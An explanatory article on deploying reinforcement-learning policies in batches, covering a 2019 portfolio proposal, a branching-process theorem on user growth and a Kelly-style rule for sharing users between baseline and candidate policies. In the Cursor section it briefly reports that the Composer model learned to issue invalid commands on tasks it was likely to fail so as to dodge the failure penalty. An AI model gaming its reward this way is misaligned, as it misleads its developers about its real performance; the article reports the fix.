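# Portfolios of policies for controlling risk in reinforcement learning from batch data

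## What does deploying policies from batch data involve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take in a sequence of decisions. In the textbook setting, the program adjusts as soon as it observes the result of an action, but many working services cannot do this. Their operators run one fixed version of the program for weeks or months, record what happens, retrain on the recordings and then choose what to run next. Every user who arrives before the next retraining gets whatever the operators chose. In 2019, Romain Laroche and Rémi Tachet des Combes of Microsoft Research Montréal proposed running several versions during the same period, including a past version considered safe, so that an operator can decide how much risk to take with the new ones.

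In a made-up example, a railway company uses a telephone assistant to rebook passengers after a cancellation and retrains it on the first of each month. One call is an episode. At each point in the call, the assistant faces a situation (what the caller has said so far, which trains still have seats) and takes an action, such as asking for the booking number, offering a train or handing the caller over to a clerk. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probabilities of the possible actions. The full record of one call is a trajectory.

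The company attaches rewards to what happens in a call, perhaps a large one for a successful rebooking and a small penalty for each extra question. The return of the call is the sum of these rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over all the calls that might come in. The arithmetic below uses a cruder score, 1 if the caller gets a new booking and 0 otherwise, so that a policy's value is simply the proportion of callers it rebooks.

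Nobody at the company knows the optimal policy, and the logs may not contain enough data to find it. If the assistant has always read the travel date back before booking, the company can't learn from the logs what happens when it skips that step. To find out, the company has to let the assistant skip the step in some calls and accept that a few callers may be booked on a train for the wrong day. This is called exploration, which means taking actions whose results are still poorly known, partly to learn what happens.

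Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform without running it, using data that other policies collected. Suppose that last month's policy skipped the read-back at random in one call out of ten. The company can use those calls to estimate how a policy that always skips it would do. This is harder for long calls with many choices. If a call contains five such choices and the old policy made each one the new way only one time in ten, then one call in 100,000 matches the new policy throughout, and a month of 10,000 calls will probably contain none. More sophisticated estimators can extract more information from the same logs, but they require further assumptions or give noisier estimates.

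### Online, single-batch and multi-batch learning

In online learning, the program can change its policy at any time, and a bad policy does limited damage because the next few interactions start to correct it. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019), which proposes the portfolio, gives two reasons why real services seldom work this way. Complete retraining takes too much computation to repeat at every step, and services often run on many separate devices whose bandwidth and memory rule out frequent updates. *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 Microsoft Research post by Laroche, adds drug tests and crop management, where one trajectory can take years, so experimenters have to run many in parallel under the same policy.

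At the other extreme is the single-batch setting, where the learner has one fixed set of recorded interactions and no further access to the environment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes, 2019) sets the usual goal, which is to train a policy guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline policy that collected the data. A baseline policy is one already in use whose performance is known well enough to count as safe. A candidate policy is a newly trained one whose true performance is still uncertain. In the single-batch setting, the company trains one candidate and decides once whether to trust it.

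"Batch reinforcement learning" here means learning from a fixed set of recorded interactions, which many researchers now call offline reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that the "batch" term can also refer to iterative learning that keeps gathering data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) drops "batch" for the same reason and notes an earlier attempt to separate "pure" from "growing" batch learning.

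*Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) describes the growing-batch, or multi-batch, setting as a cycle: deploy a fixed policy, gather an entire batch of data with it, add the batch to the earlier ones, and update the policy. The first batch often comes from the system already in use. In the framework of *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), logs from that system train the first learned policy, whose own data then train the second, and so on. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024), from Siemens, likewise starts from the observation that learning and deployment can alternate many times over the life of one industrial control installation.

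Laroche and Tachet des Combes go further and claim that real-world problems never amount to a single policy update. That is probably too strong, but it is close to the truth for a service meant to last, and it changes what counts as a good decision. With a single batch, a cautious choice only gives up some performance, but with many batches it also determines what the next training set will contain. The two researchers point out that an algorithm built for safety may penalize the exploration that would have led to a better policy later. Even without extra caution, the data tend to be poor. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues note that a few rounds with fixed policies yield much less varied data than continual interaction does.

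A bad choice, meanwhile, lasts for the whole batch. If the railway's old policy rebooks 70% of callers and the new one only 50%, and 10,000 people call that month, about 2,000 more of them hang up without a train. (A call centre would in practice pull a policy that was failing this plainly. A farm that has planted a season's crop cannot.)

### Train, enrol, collect

Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe the multi-batch setting as a three-step process. It begins with a policy $\pi_0$, a number of users $\kappa_0$ and a dataset $D_0$, which may be empty. Each batch $\beta = 1, 2, \dots, B$ then runs as follows.

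1. **Train.** The learning algorithm produces a policy $\pi_\beta$ from all the earlier datasets, together with the policies that collected them.
2. **Enrol.** A crowd of $\kappa_\beta$ users joins. Its size depends, partly by chance, on what earlier users experienced.
3. **Collect.** Each user goes through one episode under $\pi_\beta$, and the resulting $\kappa_\beta$ trajectories form the new dataset $D_\beta$.

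The goal is the total return over all users in all batches,

$$J = \sum_{\beta=1}^{B} \sum_{k=1}^{\kappa_\beta} \rho_{\beta,k},$$

where $\rho_{\beta,k}$ is the return of user $k$ in batch $\beta$. The crowd $\kappa_\beta$ appears as the upper limit of the inner sum. A policy therefore affects the total twice, first through the returns of the people it serves and then through the number of people who come afterwards. Those later users also supply the data, so a service that drives people away has less to learn from when it tries to repair itself.

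Other accounts of the setting tend to leave out the middle step, in which people enrol. *MBCAL* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, divides growing-batch learning into just data collection and policy update. Laroche and Tachet des Combes think this omission matters a great deal. Their main theorem shows that, under simplifying assumptions and apart from a degenerate case, the number of people enrolled either shrinks to zero or grows geometrically in the long run.

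The paper makes fairly loose assumptions about what enrolment depends on, which may be a person's own experience, the service's general reputation, or the size of the population it draws on. Enrolment also varies with the task, since people tolerate regular failures from a dialogue system that they would never accept from a self-driving car. Better performance does not necessarily bring more users. One counterexample is Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which according to the paper attracted attention because it failed in an entertaining way.

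### A coding assistant retrained from live use

The gap between batches can be far shorter than a month. Cursor, a code editor built around language models, has retrained two of its models on the responses of its own users. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November.)

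One of the two is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put its traffic at more than 400 million requests a day, and the time needed to release a new version and collect data for the next training step at 1.5 to 2 hours. The reward comes from whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. In Jain's simplified example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

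$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the optimal policy makes a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

Jain calls the method online reinforcement learning, but each version stays fixed while the responses to it come in, so this is the multi-batch setting with very short batches. The one difference from Laroche and Tachet des Combes's three-step process is that theirs trains on all the data collected so far. Tab's training method requires actions sampled from the policy it is improving, so once the model changes, the company can't use data from the previous version and has to deploy the new one to users to collect more.

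Cursor later applied a similar loop to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The tests are needed because, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, an update may make the model worse in unexpected ways. They also compared versions on live users, and report that for Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's figures for its own product, reported without group sizes or margins of error.

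Rewards can also be misleading. Composer's training originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes.

### Two kinds of risk

A batch may go badly because of bad luck under a sound policy, or because the policy is worse than anyone thought.

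Suppose the railway's baseline policy has run for years and rebooks 70% of callers. In months with 1,000 calls, the number of people it rebooks will vary around 700. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 14.5 calls, so most months will have between 670 and 730 rebookings. This is chance variation in outcomes under a policy whose value is known.

Now suppose the company has trained a candidate policy and believes, from its logs, that the candidate is equally likely to rebook 80% of callers or 60%. Its expected value is 70%, the same as the baseline's, but the number of callers rebooked that month will be near 800 or near 600, and hardly ever near 700. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about how good the untried policy is.

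If callers' outcomes are independent once the policy is given, the variance of the batch's average return $\hat\rho$ splits into exactly these two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho) = \frac{E[\sigma^2(V)]}{\kappa} + \mathrm{Var}(V).$$

Here $V$ is the policy's true value, $\sigma^2(V)$ is the variance of a single caller's return at that value, and $\kappa$ is the size of the crowd. For the candidate the first term is $0.2/1000 = 0.0002$ and the second is $0.01$, fifty times as large. With 100,000 callers the first term almost vanishes and the second has not moved. A bigger crowd averages out luck, but it gives no protection against a bad policy, since every caller that month gets the same one. (Nor does it help against luck that all callers share, such as a snowstorm, which breaks the independence assumption.)

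Running the candidate for a month removes the second kind of risk, because a month of calls is more than enough to tell 60% from 80%. But if the candidate turns out to be worse, that month's callers will already have received worse service.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe two kinds of risk, one in the collected data and one in training. The policy, the environment and the rewards all add randomness to the data, and users differ from one another and change over time. In training, some datasets lead the learning algorithm to a bad policy, and some algorithms produce worse policies on average when given more data. The two kinds are connected because chance in one batch can cause the algorithm to overestimate how well a poor policy performs when it trains the next one.

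This second risk does not show up in average performance. Microsoft Research's post describes a benchmark on a small grid world with 25 states, where every algorithm shown beat the baseline on average. The post also reports the mean performance over the worst 1% of runs, where each run consists of collecting a dataset and training a policy on it. By that measure, ordinary reinforcement learning was unreliable. According to the post, this is because a dataset leaves blind spots, and an algorithm searching hard for high returns will wrongly predict them there.

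### The 2019 proposal

Laroche and Tachet des Combes propose using a portfolio in the last paragraph of their paper. They argue that an operator who has watched several batches can estimate how users' returns affect later enrolment, and can judge from this whether to favour risk or safety. They then recommend A/B testing two or more policies, one of them a safe past policy, to "balance the desired amount of risk and explore new policies at the same time". A/B testing means splitting users between versions and comparing the results. For the railway, February's policy might take 90% of March's calls and the new candidate the other 10%. The two policies together are the portfolio, and the percentages are their shares.

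Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that this helps "even without online optimization", meaning when the shares stay fixed for the whole batch. They cite earlier work on algorithm selection for cases where an algorithm adjusts the shares as results come in. They do not say how to choose the candidates or how large each one's share should be.

The paper offers thin support for a general claim about risk. It is four pages long and appeared at the 2019 Multidisciplinary Conference on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making. The organisers invited extended abstracts of one to four pages, said they would review them for relevance and quality, and ruled out published proceedings (Hartley, *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making (RLDM2019) Call for Abstracts*, 2018). Laroche and Tachet des Combes omit their proofs for lack of space. They report no experiment with a portfolio. They mention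 one simulation, which concerns a bound on the probability that the crowd keeps growing, but leave out its results. Their formal process has a single policy in each batch, so the theorem about crowds does not directly cover the arrangement they recommend.

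## How does a policy's quality decide whether the system keeps its users?

To measure how the assistant's quality affects enrolment, suppose the railway company counts how many people in the next batch each caller accounts for: none if she gives up on the assistant, one if she returns alone, two if she returns and brings somebody with her. The average of these counts over batch $\beta$ is the growth rate $\hat g_\beta$. Each crowd is the previous crowd times its growth rate, so Laroche and Tachet des Combes write it as the starting crowd times a product:

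$$\kappa_\beta = \kappa_{\beta-1}\,\hat g_{\beta-1} = \kappa_0 \prod_{\beta'=0}^{\beta-1} \hat g_{\beta'}.$$

If the company starts with 10,000 callers, growth rates of 1.1, 1.2 and 0.8 leave it with 10,560. If the third rate had also been 1.2, it would have 15,840. Good months afterwards multiply both numbers equally, so one bad batch leaves the company with a third fewer callers in every later month than it would have had.

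With this product in place of the crowd sizes, and $\hat\rho_\beta$ for the average return in batch $\beta$, the total return becomes

$$J = \kappa_0 \sum_{\beta=1}^{B} \hat\rho_\beta \prod_{\beta'=0}^{\beta-1} \hat g_{\beta'}.$$

A policy that earns less per user can still earn more in total if its user base grows faster. For example, if a system starts with 1,000 users and runs one fixed policy for ten batches, a policy that earns 0.10 per user and grows the user base by a factor of 1.2 each batch earns about 3,115 in total. A policy that earns 0.12 per user but grows the user base by a factor of only 1.1 earns about 2,104.

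### What the theorem assumes

To find out where the product leads in the long run, Laroche and Tachet des Combes simplify the process. They assume that every user's return lies between −1 and 1, and that the relation between experience and enrolment stays the same over time. They also assume that each user brings a limited number of people to the next batch, independently of the other users, and that this number depends only on her latest episode. The simplified process leaves out the service's public image and the size of the population it draws on, which they had listed among the influences on enrolment. They note that the number of users can now grow without limit.

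They also assume that similar policies bring in similar numbers of people. Specifically, they assume that the expected difference in enrolment between two policies is at most a constant times the largest difference between their action probabilities in any situation.

The final assumption is that the policies converge to some limit $\pi_\infty$. The argument for it is that either the users eventually leave and no more data arrive, or the dataset becomes so large that another batch hardly changes what the algorithm learns. The limit need not be a good policy. A railway assistant satisfies the assumption even if it settles permanently on a mediocre routine because it never collected the data that would have revealed a better one.

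### Extinction or geometric growth

As the policies converge, the expected growth rate approaches $g_\infty$, the growth rate of the limit policy. Theorem 1 gives two possible long-run outcomes, depending on the value of $g_\infty$.

If $g_\infty$ is at most 1, the number of users falls to zero with probability 1, so the dataset and the total return both stay finite. If $g_\infty$ is above 1, the number of users eventually grows geometrically with some probability $p_\infty > 0$, by a factor of about $g_\infty$ per batch. The total return then diverges to plus infinity or minus infinity, depending on whether the average user brings a gain or a loss. With the remaining probability $1 - p_\infty$, the number of users still falls to zero.

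The theorem excludes one degenerate case, where every user under the limit policy brings exactly one person. Chance then no longer affects enrolment, and the number of users may stay the same.

The result comes from the theory of branching processes, which Francis Galton and Henry William Watson used in the 1870s to study how surnames die out. Once the number of users reaches zero, it stays there, because nobody remains to bring anyone back. On average, the number grows if the growth rate is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if the rate is below 1. At exactly 1, the average stays constant, but random changes eventually bring the number to zero.

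Such a population can take a very long time to die out. *A unifying approach to branching processes in varying environment* (Kersting, 2017) gives formulas for the probability that it survives $n$ generations. If each user brings two people or none with equal probability, one user's line survives $n$ batches with probability roughly $2/n$. A system that starts with 10,000 users would then have an even chance of lasting about 29,000 batches, or 2,400 years at one batch a month.

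Kersting's criteria also show that Theorem 1 can fail when the growth rate tends to exactly 1. Suppose users bring two people or none, and the expected growth rate in batch $n$ is $1 + 2/n$ from the second batch on. The rate tends to 1, so the theorem implies that the crowd is certain to die out. But the expected crowd grows in proportion to $n^2$, which by Kersting's criterion is fast enough to give the crowd a positive chance of surviving forever. If it survives, it neither vanishes nor grows geometrically. To guarantee extinction, the theorem needs a limit strictly below 1, or a rate that approaches 1 quickly enough. This gap is narrow because, in an unlimited market, a growth rate would settle at exactly 1 only by coincidence.

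### How likely is a good policy to survive?

For the growing case, Laroche and Tachet des Combes give a lower bound on the probability of geometric growth. In slightly simplified notation, their Equation 11 is

$$p_\infty \;\ge\; 1 - \min_{1<\mu<\mu_0}\left\{\frac{\sigma_0^2\,\mu}{\kappa(\mu_0-\mu)^2(\mu-1)}\,,\;\; \frac{e^{-2\kappa(\mu_0-\mu)^2/g_{\max}^2}}{1-e^{-2\kappa(\mu-1)(\mu_0-\mu)^2/g_{\max}^2}}\right\}.$$

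Here $\kappa$ is the number of users in some batch, and from that batch on the expected growth rate is at least $\mu_0 > 1$. The number of people one user brings has variance at most $\sigma_0^2$ and never exceeds $g_{\max}$. Finally, $\mu$ is a growth target somewhat below $\mu_0$ that can be chosen freely to make the bound as tight as possible.

The formula follows from the fact that a crowd that grows by at least the factor $\mu$ in every batch cannot die out, so it is enough to limit the probability that it ever misses this target. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average strays far from its expected value, the probability of missing it in the first batch is at most $\sigma_0^2/(\kappa(\mu_0-\mu)^2)$. If the crowd meets the target, the next crowd is at least $\mu$ times as large, and the limit for the next batch is smaller by the same factor. The limits for all batches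 add up to the first one times $\mu/(\mu-1)$, which is the left-hand fraction. The right-hand fraction comes from the same reasoning with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the maximum $g_{\max}$ instead of the variance. This fraction shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows, so it gives a much stronger limit for large crowds.

A fixed policy allows an exact check. Suppose each user brings two users with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so that the growth rate is 1.2. Let $q$ be the probability that the line starting from a single user eventually dies out. Either the user brings nobody, or she brings two people whose lines both die out, and therefore

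$$q = 0.4 + 0.6\,q^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies because the growth rate is above 1. A service with a single user under this good policy is therefore more likely to fail than to survive. With ten users, all ten lines must die out for the service to fail, which has probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%. With 100 users, the probability is about 2 in a billion billion.

Equation 11 is far more pessimistic. For 100 users both fractions exceed 1 whatever $\mu$ one chooses, so the bound guarantees nothing at all. It starts to give a positive probability at around 180 users, and at 1,000 it guarantees survival with a probability above 0.999. Laroche and Tachet des Combes themselves report that the bound is not tight. For a fixed policy there is a better one in the older literature, Haldane's inequality. Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner (2014), in *On the Establishment, Persistence,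 and Inevitable Extinction of Populations*, use it to limit the probability that a population of $z$ individuals with mean offspring $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ dies out early:

$$\left(1 - \frac{2(m-1)}{\sigma^2 + m(m-1)}\right)^z.$$

With $m = 1.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.96$, the expression in brackets is exactly 2/3, so here the inequality reproduces the true answer.

With thousands of users, then, bad luck under a sound policy is a minor risk. The main danger is a policy whose growth rate is below 1. At a steady rate of 0.9, 10,000 users fall below 100 after about 44 batches, and starting with more users only delays the decline. The company should be able to detect the problem early, at least under the theorem's assumptions. With 1,000 users and the variance of the example, it can estimate the growth rate from a single batch with a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to easily tell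 0.9 from 1.2. A service that has just launched with a few dozen users is more vulnerable to bad luck and can't estimate its growth rate as precisely.

### Profitable, then viable, then effective

Once the total return can be infinite, maximising its expected value is no longer a useful instruction. Laroche and Tachet des Combes turn instead to the operator's utility, a measure of how satisfied the operator is with a given total, and adopt a logarithmic form that goes back to Bernoulli:

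$$\Upsilon(J) = \mathrm{sign}(J)\,\log(1+|J|).$$

For large gains, each doubling of the total adds the same amount of satisfaction, so an operator with this utility will turn down some gambles that are favourable on average.

From this they rank three goals. The most important is a positive average return for the limit policy, since otherwise a growing crowd only multiplies the losses. The second is the product of $p_\infty$ and the average logarithm of the growth rate in the cases where the crowd grows. The third, the size of the average return, matters only marginally. In their words, the service should first be profitable for its owner, then viable, and only then effective.

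The reason for this order is easiest to see when the crowd is growing and the average return $\rho_\infty$ is positive. The total return is then roughly a constant times $\rho_\infty\, g_\infty^B$, and its logarithm is

$$\log J \approx B \log g_\infty + \log \rho_\infty + \text{constant}.$$

Doubling the average return adds 0.69 to the utility, however long the service runs. Raising the growth rate from 1.1 to 1.2 adds about 0.087 with each further batch, so it always adds more over a long enough run. If all the users leave, the total stays finite and contributes nothing that increases with $B$, so the growth term is multiplied by the probability $p_\infty$.

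The same policy usually serves all three goals, because people come back to a service that works. But Laroche and Tachet des Combes point out that a service can be "too good" and lose future customers by solving their problem permanently. They give this as the reason planned obsolescence exists.

The ranking depends on an unlimited number of batches in an unlimited market. It also depends on a positive reward meaning a profit, which is true only if the designer chose the rewards that way. The railway's assistant scores 1 for a rebooked caller and 0 otherwise, so its average return is positive even if it is ruining the company.

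### When users share the same luck

The theorem assumes that each user decides independently and from her own experience alone. This excludes events such as an article in a national newspaper, which can drive away satisfied and dissatisfied callers together. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) instead treats the users as a population that learns partly by imitation and word of mouth, so each group's growth depends on the state of the whole population.

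Shared shocks change the condition for survival. *Criticality for branching processes in random environment* (Afanasyev, Geiger and colleagues, 2005) studies populations in which all members of a generation share one randomly drawn offspring distribution. When the average logarithm of the growth rate exists, survival depends on that average being positive, and an average growth rate above 1 is not enough.

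Suppose the railway's growth rate is 1.9 in months with good press and 0.5 in months with bad press, and the two are equally likely. The average is 1.2, as in the earlier example, where ten users had a 98.3% chance of lasting success. But a good month and a bad month together multiply the crowd by only $1.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. The average logarithm of the growth rate is therefore negative, so the crowd is certain to die out.

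A larger crowd helps very little here. Afanasyev and colleagues show that, for a given history of shocks, the probability of having survived is at most the starting crowd times the lowest value that the product of growth rates has reached so far. A million callers buy the company time, typically something like 540 months at these rates, and then the result is the same. So the reassuring conclusion about large crowds holds only for luck that strikes users one at a time. (The example also requires the shocks to go on forever with the same strength, which is a lot to ask of newspapers.)

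### Full markets and new arrivals

No railway has infinitely many passengers. Hamza and colleagues study populations in a habitat with a carrying capacity $K$, the size at which growth stops. In their simplest model an individual has two offspring with probability $K/(K+z)$ when the population is $z$, and otherwise none. The growth rate is then

$$\frac{2K}{K+z},$$

which is above 1 while the population is smaller than $K$ and below 1 when it is larger. A population that survives its early days reaches the neighbourhood of $K$ in a time proportional to $\log K$. It stays there for a time that increases exponentially with $K$, and only then dies out.

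Formally, this agrees with the pessimistic half of Theorem 1. In practice, the long plateau matters most, and it is neither of the theorem's two outcomes. The plateau also undermines the order of goals, because once a service has all the users it will get, total return grows in proportion to the average return per user, and effectiveness is no longer a marginal concern.

The theorem also leaves out people who try a service without any present user having brought them. The earlier model that Laroche and Tachet des Combes cite as a precedent for their simplifying assumptions does include them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, let the expected number of users in group $k$ develop as

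$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's expected loss under the current model, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is a fixed number of newcomers. With 1,000 newcomers per batch and 80% retention, a group settles at 5,000 users. If retention is 60%, it settles at 2,500. Quality therefore decides how large the crowd is, but it cannot reduce the crowd to nothing. Even a policy that drives away every single user leaves 1,000 people in the next batch, and with retention back at 80% the group climbs to about 3,700 within five more.

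A disastrous batch does serious harm, but the service recovers if it has a steady inflow of new users, while without that inflow the batch can end the service. This may be the most important difference between the two models for an operator deciding how much risk to take.

### An average that hides a shrinking group

Hashimoto and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a model serves some groups worse than others. Suppose 80% of the railway's callers have a growth rate of 1.1 and the other 20%, who speak with an accent the assistant handles poorly, have a rate of 0.7. The overall rate starts at 1.02 and rises towards 1.1 as the second group shrinks. After ten batches that group makes up only 0.3% of callers, so few of its members are left to supply the data that might have taught the assistant to understand them. The company's growth figures have improved throughout.

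In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues gave two groups the same number of newcomers and nearly the same initial accuracy. Small random differences grew as the model retrained on the users who had stayed, and on most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after 300 rounds. When they trained the model to limit the worst losses instead of the average loss, accuracy held at about 80%.

They also tested an autocomplete system with 1,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who copied out tweets with its help and then said whether they would keep using it. For tweets in African-American English, the alternative training method raised the median retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85. They calculated how the user groups would develop in the long run by feeding these answers into the equation above, and did not observe which users actually left.

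In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and counted a user as lost after 30 days without activity. Nearly half of the listeners with mostly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The difference is consistent with people leaving when recommendations suit them badly, though niche listeners may have other reasons to leave.

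In their accompanying model, an online recommender serves two groups that visit more often after good recommendations and less often after bad ones. One group can disappear entirely, but Shashidhar and colleagues prove that both cannot. The recommender adjusts to whoever is present much faster than users change their habits, so it always serves at least one group better than guessing would. A system that retrains once a month lacks this protection, since its users may well react before it does. In one of their simulations, both groups visit more often at first, but then the trend reverses and the niche group drops out, so the growth in the first few batches would have misled anyone watching.

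### Do people leave after one bad experience?

The growth rate in Theorem 1 responds at once because enrolment depends only on a user's latest episode. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured the effect of a single bad experience, a refused request, using logs of 15 language models. He compared conversations in which a model happened to refuse a request with conversations in which the same model answered a nearly identical one. He obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user population. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the probability that the user sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though one of those estimates was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users trying the refused request again.

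Those figures cover only the rest of one conversation, not whether the user comes back later. Kireyev cites a 2020 chatbot study by Li and colleagues on long-term abandonment. About 45% of the abandonments in that study came after a single error that stalled the conversation, and 90% came after three or fewer. So roughly half of the users who left had tolerated more than one such error. Shashidhar and colleagues assume this kind of tolerance in their model.

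Users who leave may also come back. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on the model platform OpenRouter, found that several groups of DeepSeek users became more active again after an initial period of departures. In the group that first used DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the rise came around the third month. A branching process cannot represent a user who skips two batches and then returns.

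Retention alone would also sustain very few services of this kind. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that 47.2% of experienced users who tried a given AI model used it again within twelve weeks, but only 6.9% were still active in the twelfth week. Among less experienced users, the figures were 39.8% and 4.4%. Some of those who left had presumably moved to a newer model. Still, when so many users leave, a growth rate above 1 has to come almost entirely from recruitment, which depends on reputation, price and advertising as well as on users' latest episodes.

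Users' tolerance for bad service makes the growth rate harder to use as a warning. If the railway's callers typically put up with two bad calls before they give up, the company may run a poor candidate policy throughout March and lose hardly any users in April. The users leave in May or June, when a different policy is running, and the company may well blame that one.

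## Why does mixing policies give finer control of risk than choosing one?

Mixing policies does not raise the return that a company can expect from its next batch. If policy $i$ serves a share $w_i$ of the users and earns $V_i$ per user on average, the portfolio earns

$$V(w) = \sum_i w_i V_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

and a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, use the same identity for any expected quantity, such as a cost or the frequency of a situation. So if only the expected return of a single batch matters, the company should give every user the policy with the highest expected return, however uncertain that policy is. (The formula assumes that the treatment of one user does not affect another. Two versions of the railway assistant that compete for the last seats on the same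 train would break it.)

A portfolio is worth having only if the company cares about more than this average. It may need every batch to stay above some level, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, or want data on the candidate for later batches.

### A limit on the worst case

Suppose the railway's baseline policy multiplies the crowd by 1.05 per batch. The company has also trained a candidate policy, and it estimates from its logs that the candidate has a 60% chance of multiplying the crowd by 1.5 and a 40% chance of halving it. The candidate's expected growth factor is 1.10, a little above the baseline's. But only one of the two possible factors is the true one, and it applies to every caller who gets the candidate.

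If the company has to choose one policy for everybody, its worst case is either 1.05 or 0.5, with nothing in between. If it gives the candidate a share $w$, the growth rate is $1.05 + 0.45w$ when the candidate is good and

$$1.05 - 0.55w$$

when it is bad, so the company can have any worst case between the two. A company that can't afford a growth rate below 0.95 can set $w$ as high as $0.10/0.55$, or 18%. With 10,000 callers, about 1,800 then get the candidate. The next crowd will be about 11,300 or 9,500, where the candidate alone would have led to 15,000 or 5,000.

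The split also reduces the variance that comes from not knowing how good the candidate is. Serving more people does not reduce this variance. It is proportional to the square of the candidate's share, so at 18% it is about a thirtieth of what it would be if the candidate served everyone.

Chance also affects the growth rate. With only 100 callers, it can easily move the rate by 0.1 either way, so a small service gains much less from setting the share precisely.

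The 18% also assumes that the candidate's growth rate can't fall below 0.5. A company that doubts this can plan for the worst case, in which nobody who gets the candidate calls again. The baseline's callers still produce a growth rate of $1.05(1-w)$, which is at least 0.95 for any share $w$ up to 9.5%. This guarantee needs no estimate of the candidate's quality, and it is probably the best argument for splitting users. It holds only if the two groups stay separate, because if callers who had a bad experience with the candidate put off the others, the damage can exceed the candidate's share.

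### The share that makes the crowd grow fastest

The floor of 0.95 limits how much risk the company may take, but it may not be worth taking that much. Under the logarithmic utility that Laroche and Tachet des Combes adopt, what counts over many batches is the expected logarithm of the growth rate:

$$L(w) = 0.6\,\ln(1.05 + 0.45w) + 0.4\,\ln(1.05 - 0.55w).$$

| Candidate's share | Growth if good | Growth if bad | Expected growth | Expected log growth |
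|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.050 | 0.049 |
| 18% | 1.13 | 0.95 | 1.059 | 0.054 |
| 21% | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.061 | 0.054 |
| 42% | 1.24 | 0.82 | 1.071 | 0.049 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.100 | −0.034 |

Expected growth rises all the way to 100%, as the linearity argument requires, but expected log growth peaks at 21%. In general, let the baseline's growth rate be $g$, and let the candidate add $u$ to it with probability $p$ and subtract $d$ otherwise. Setting the derivative of the expected logarithm to zero gives

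$$w^* = g\left(\frac{p}{d} - \frac{1-p}{u}\right) = 1.05\left(\frac{0.6}{0.55} - \frac{0.4}{0.45}\right) \approx 0.21,$$

provided the result lies between 0 and 1.

John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out this kind of rule in 1956 for a gambler who bets repeatedly at favourable odds and reinvests the winnings. The gambler's capital multiplies from bet to bet, as the crowd does from batch to batch, and the money he doesn't bet corresponds to the users who stay with the baseline.

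Suppose the company trains a new candidate with the same odds every month. After 50 months, the crowd is 11.5 times its starting size with the baseline alone, and 14.8 times in the median run if each new candidate gets a 21% share. If each candidate gets the whole crowd instead, the crowd grows to 117 times its starting size on average, but a few very lucky runs account for most of that average. In the median run, 30 candidates are good and 20 are bad, and the crowd shrinks by more than 80%. If this continued forever, the crowd would be certain to die out, as in the earlier example of good and bad press.

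Kelly's rule gives a share to every candidate whose expected growth rate is above the baseline's, however bad its worst case, and to no others. But the share is very sensitive to the odds. If the candidate has a 55% chance of being good, the best share is zero, and at 65% it is 42%. Few companies could distinguish these probabilities using a month of logs. Overshooting is also worse than undershooting, since doubling the best share eliminates the advantage over the baseline, while halving it preserves three quarters of that advantage. A sensible operator would therefore stay well below the calculated optimum. In this example, the floor of 0.95 has almost no downside.

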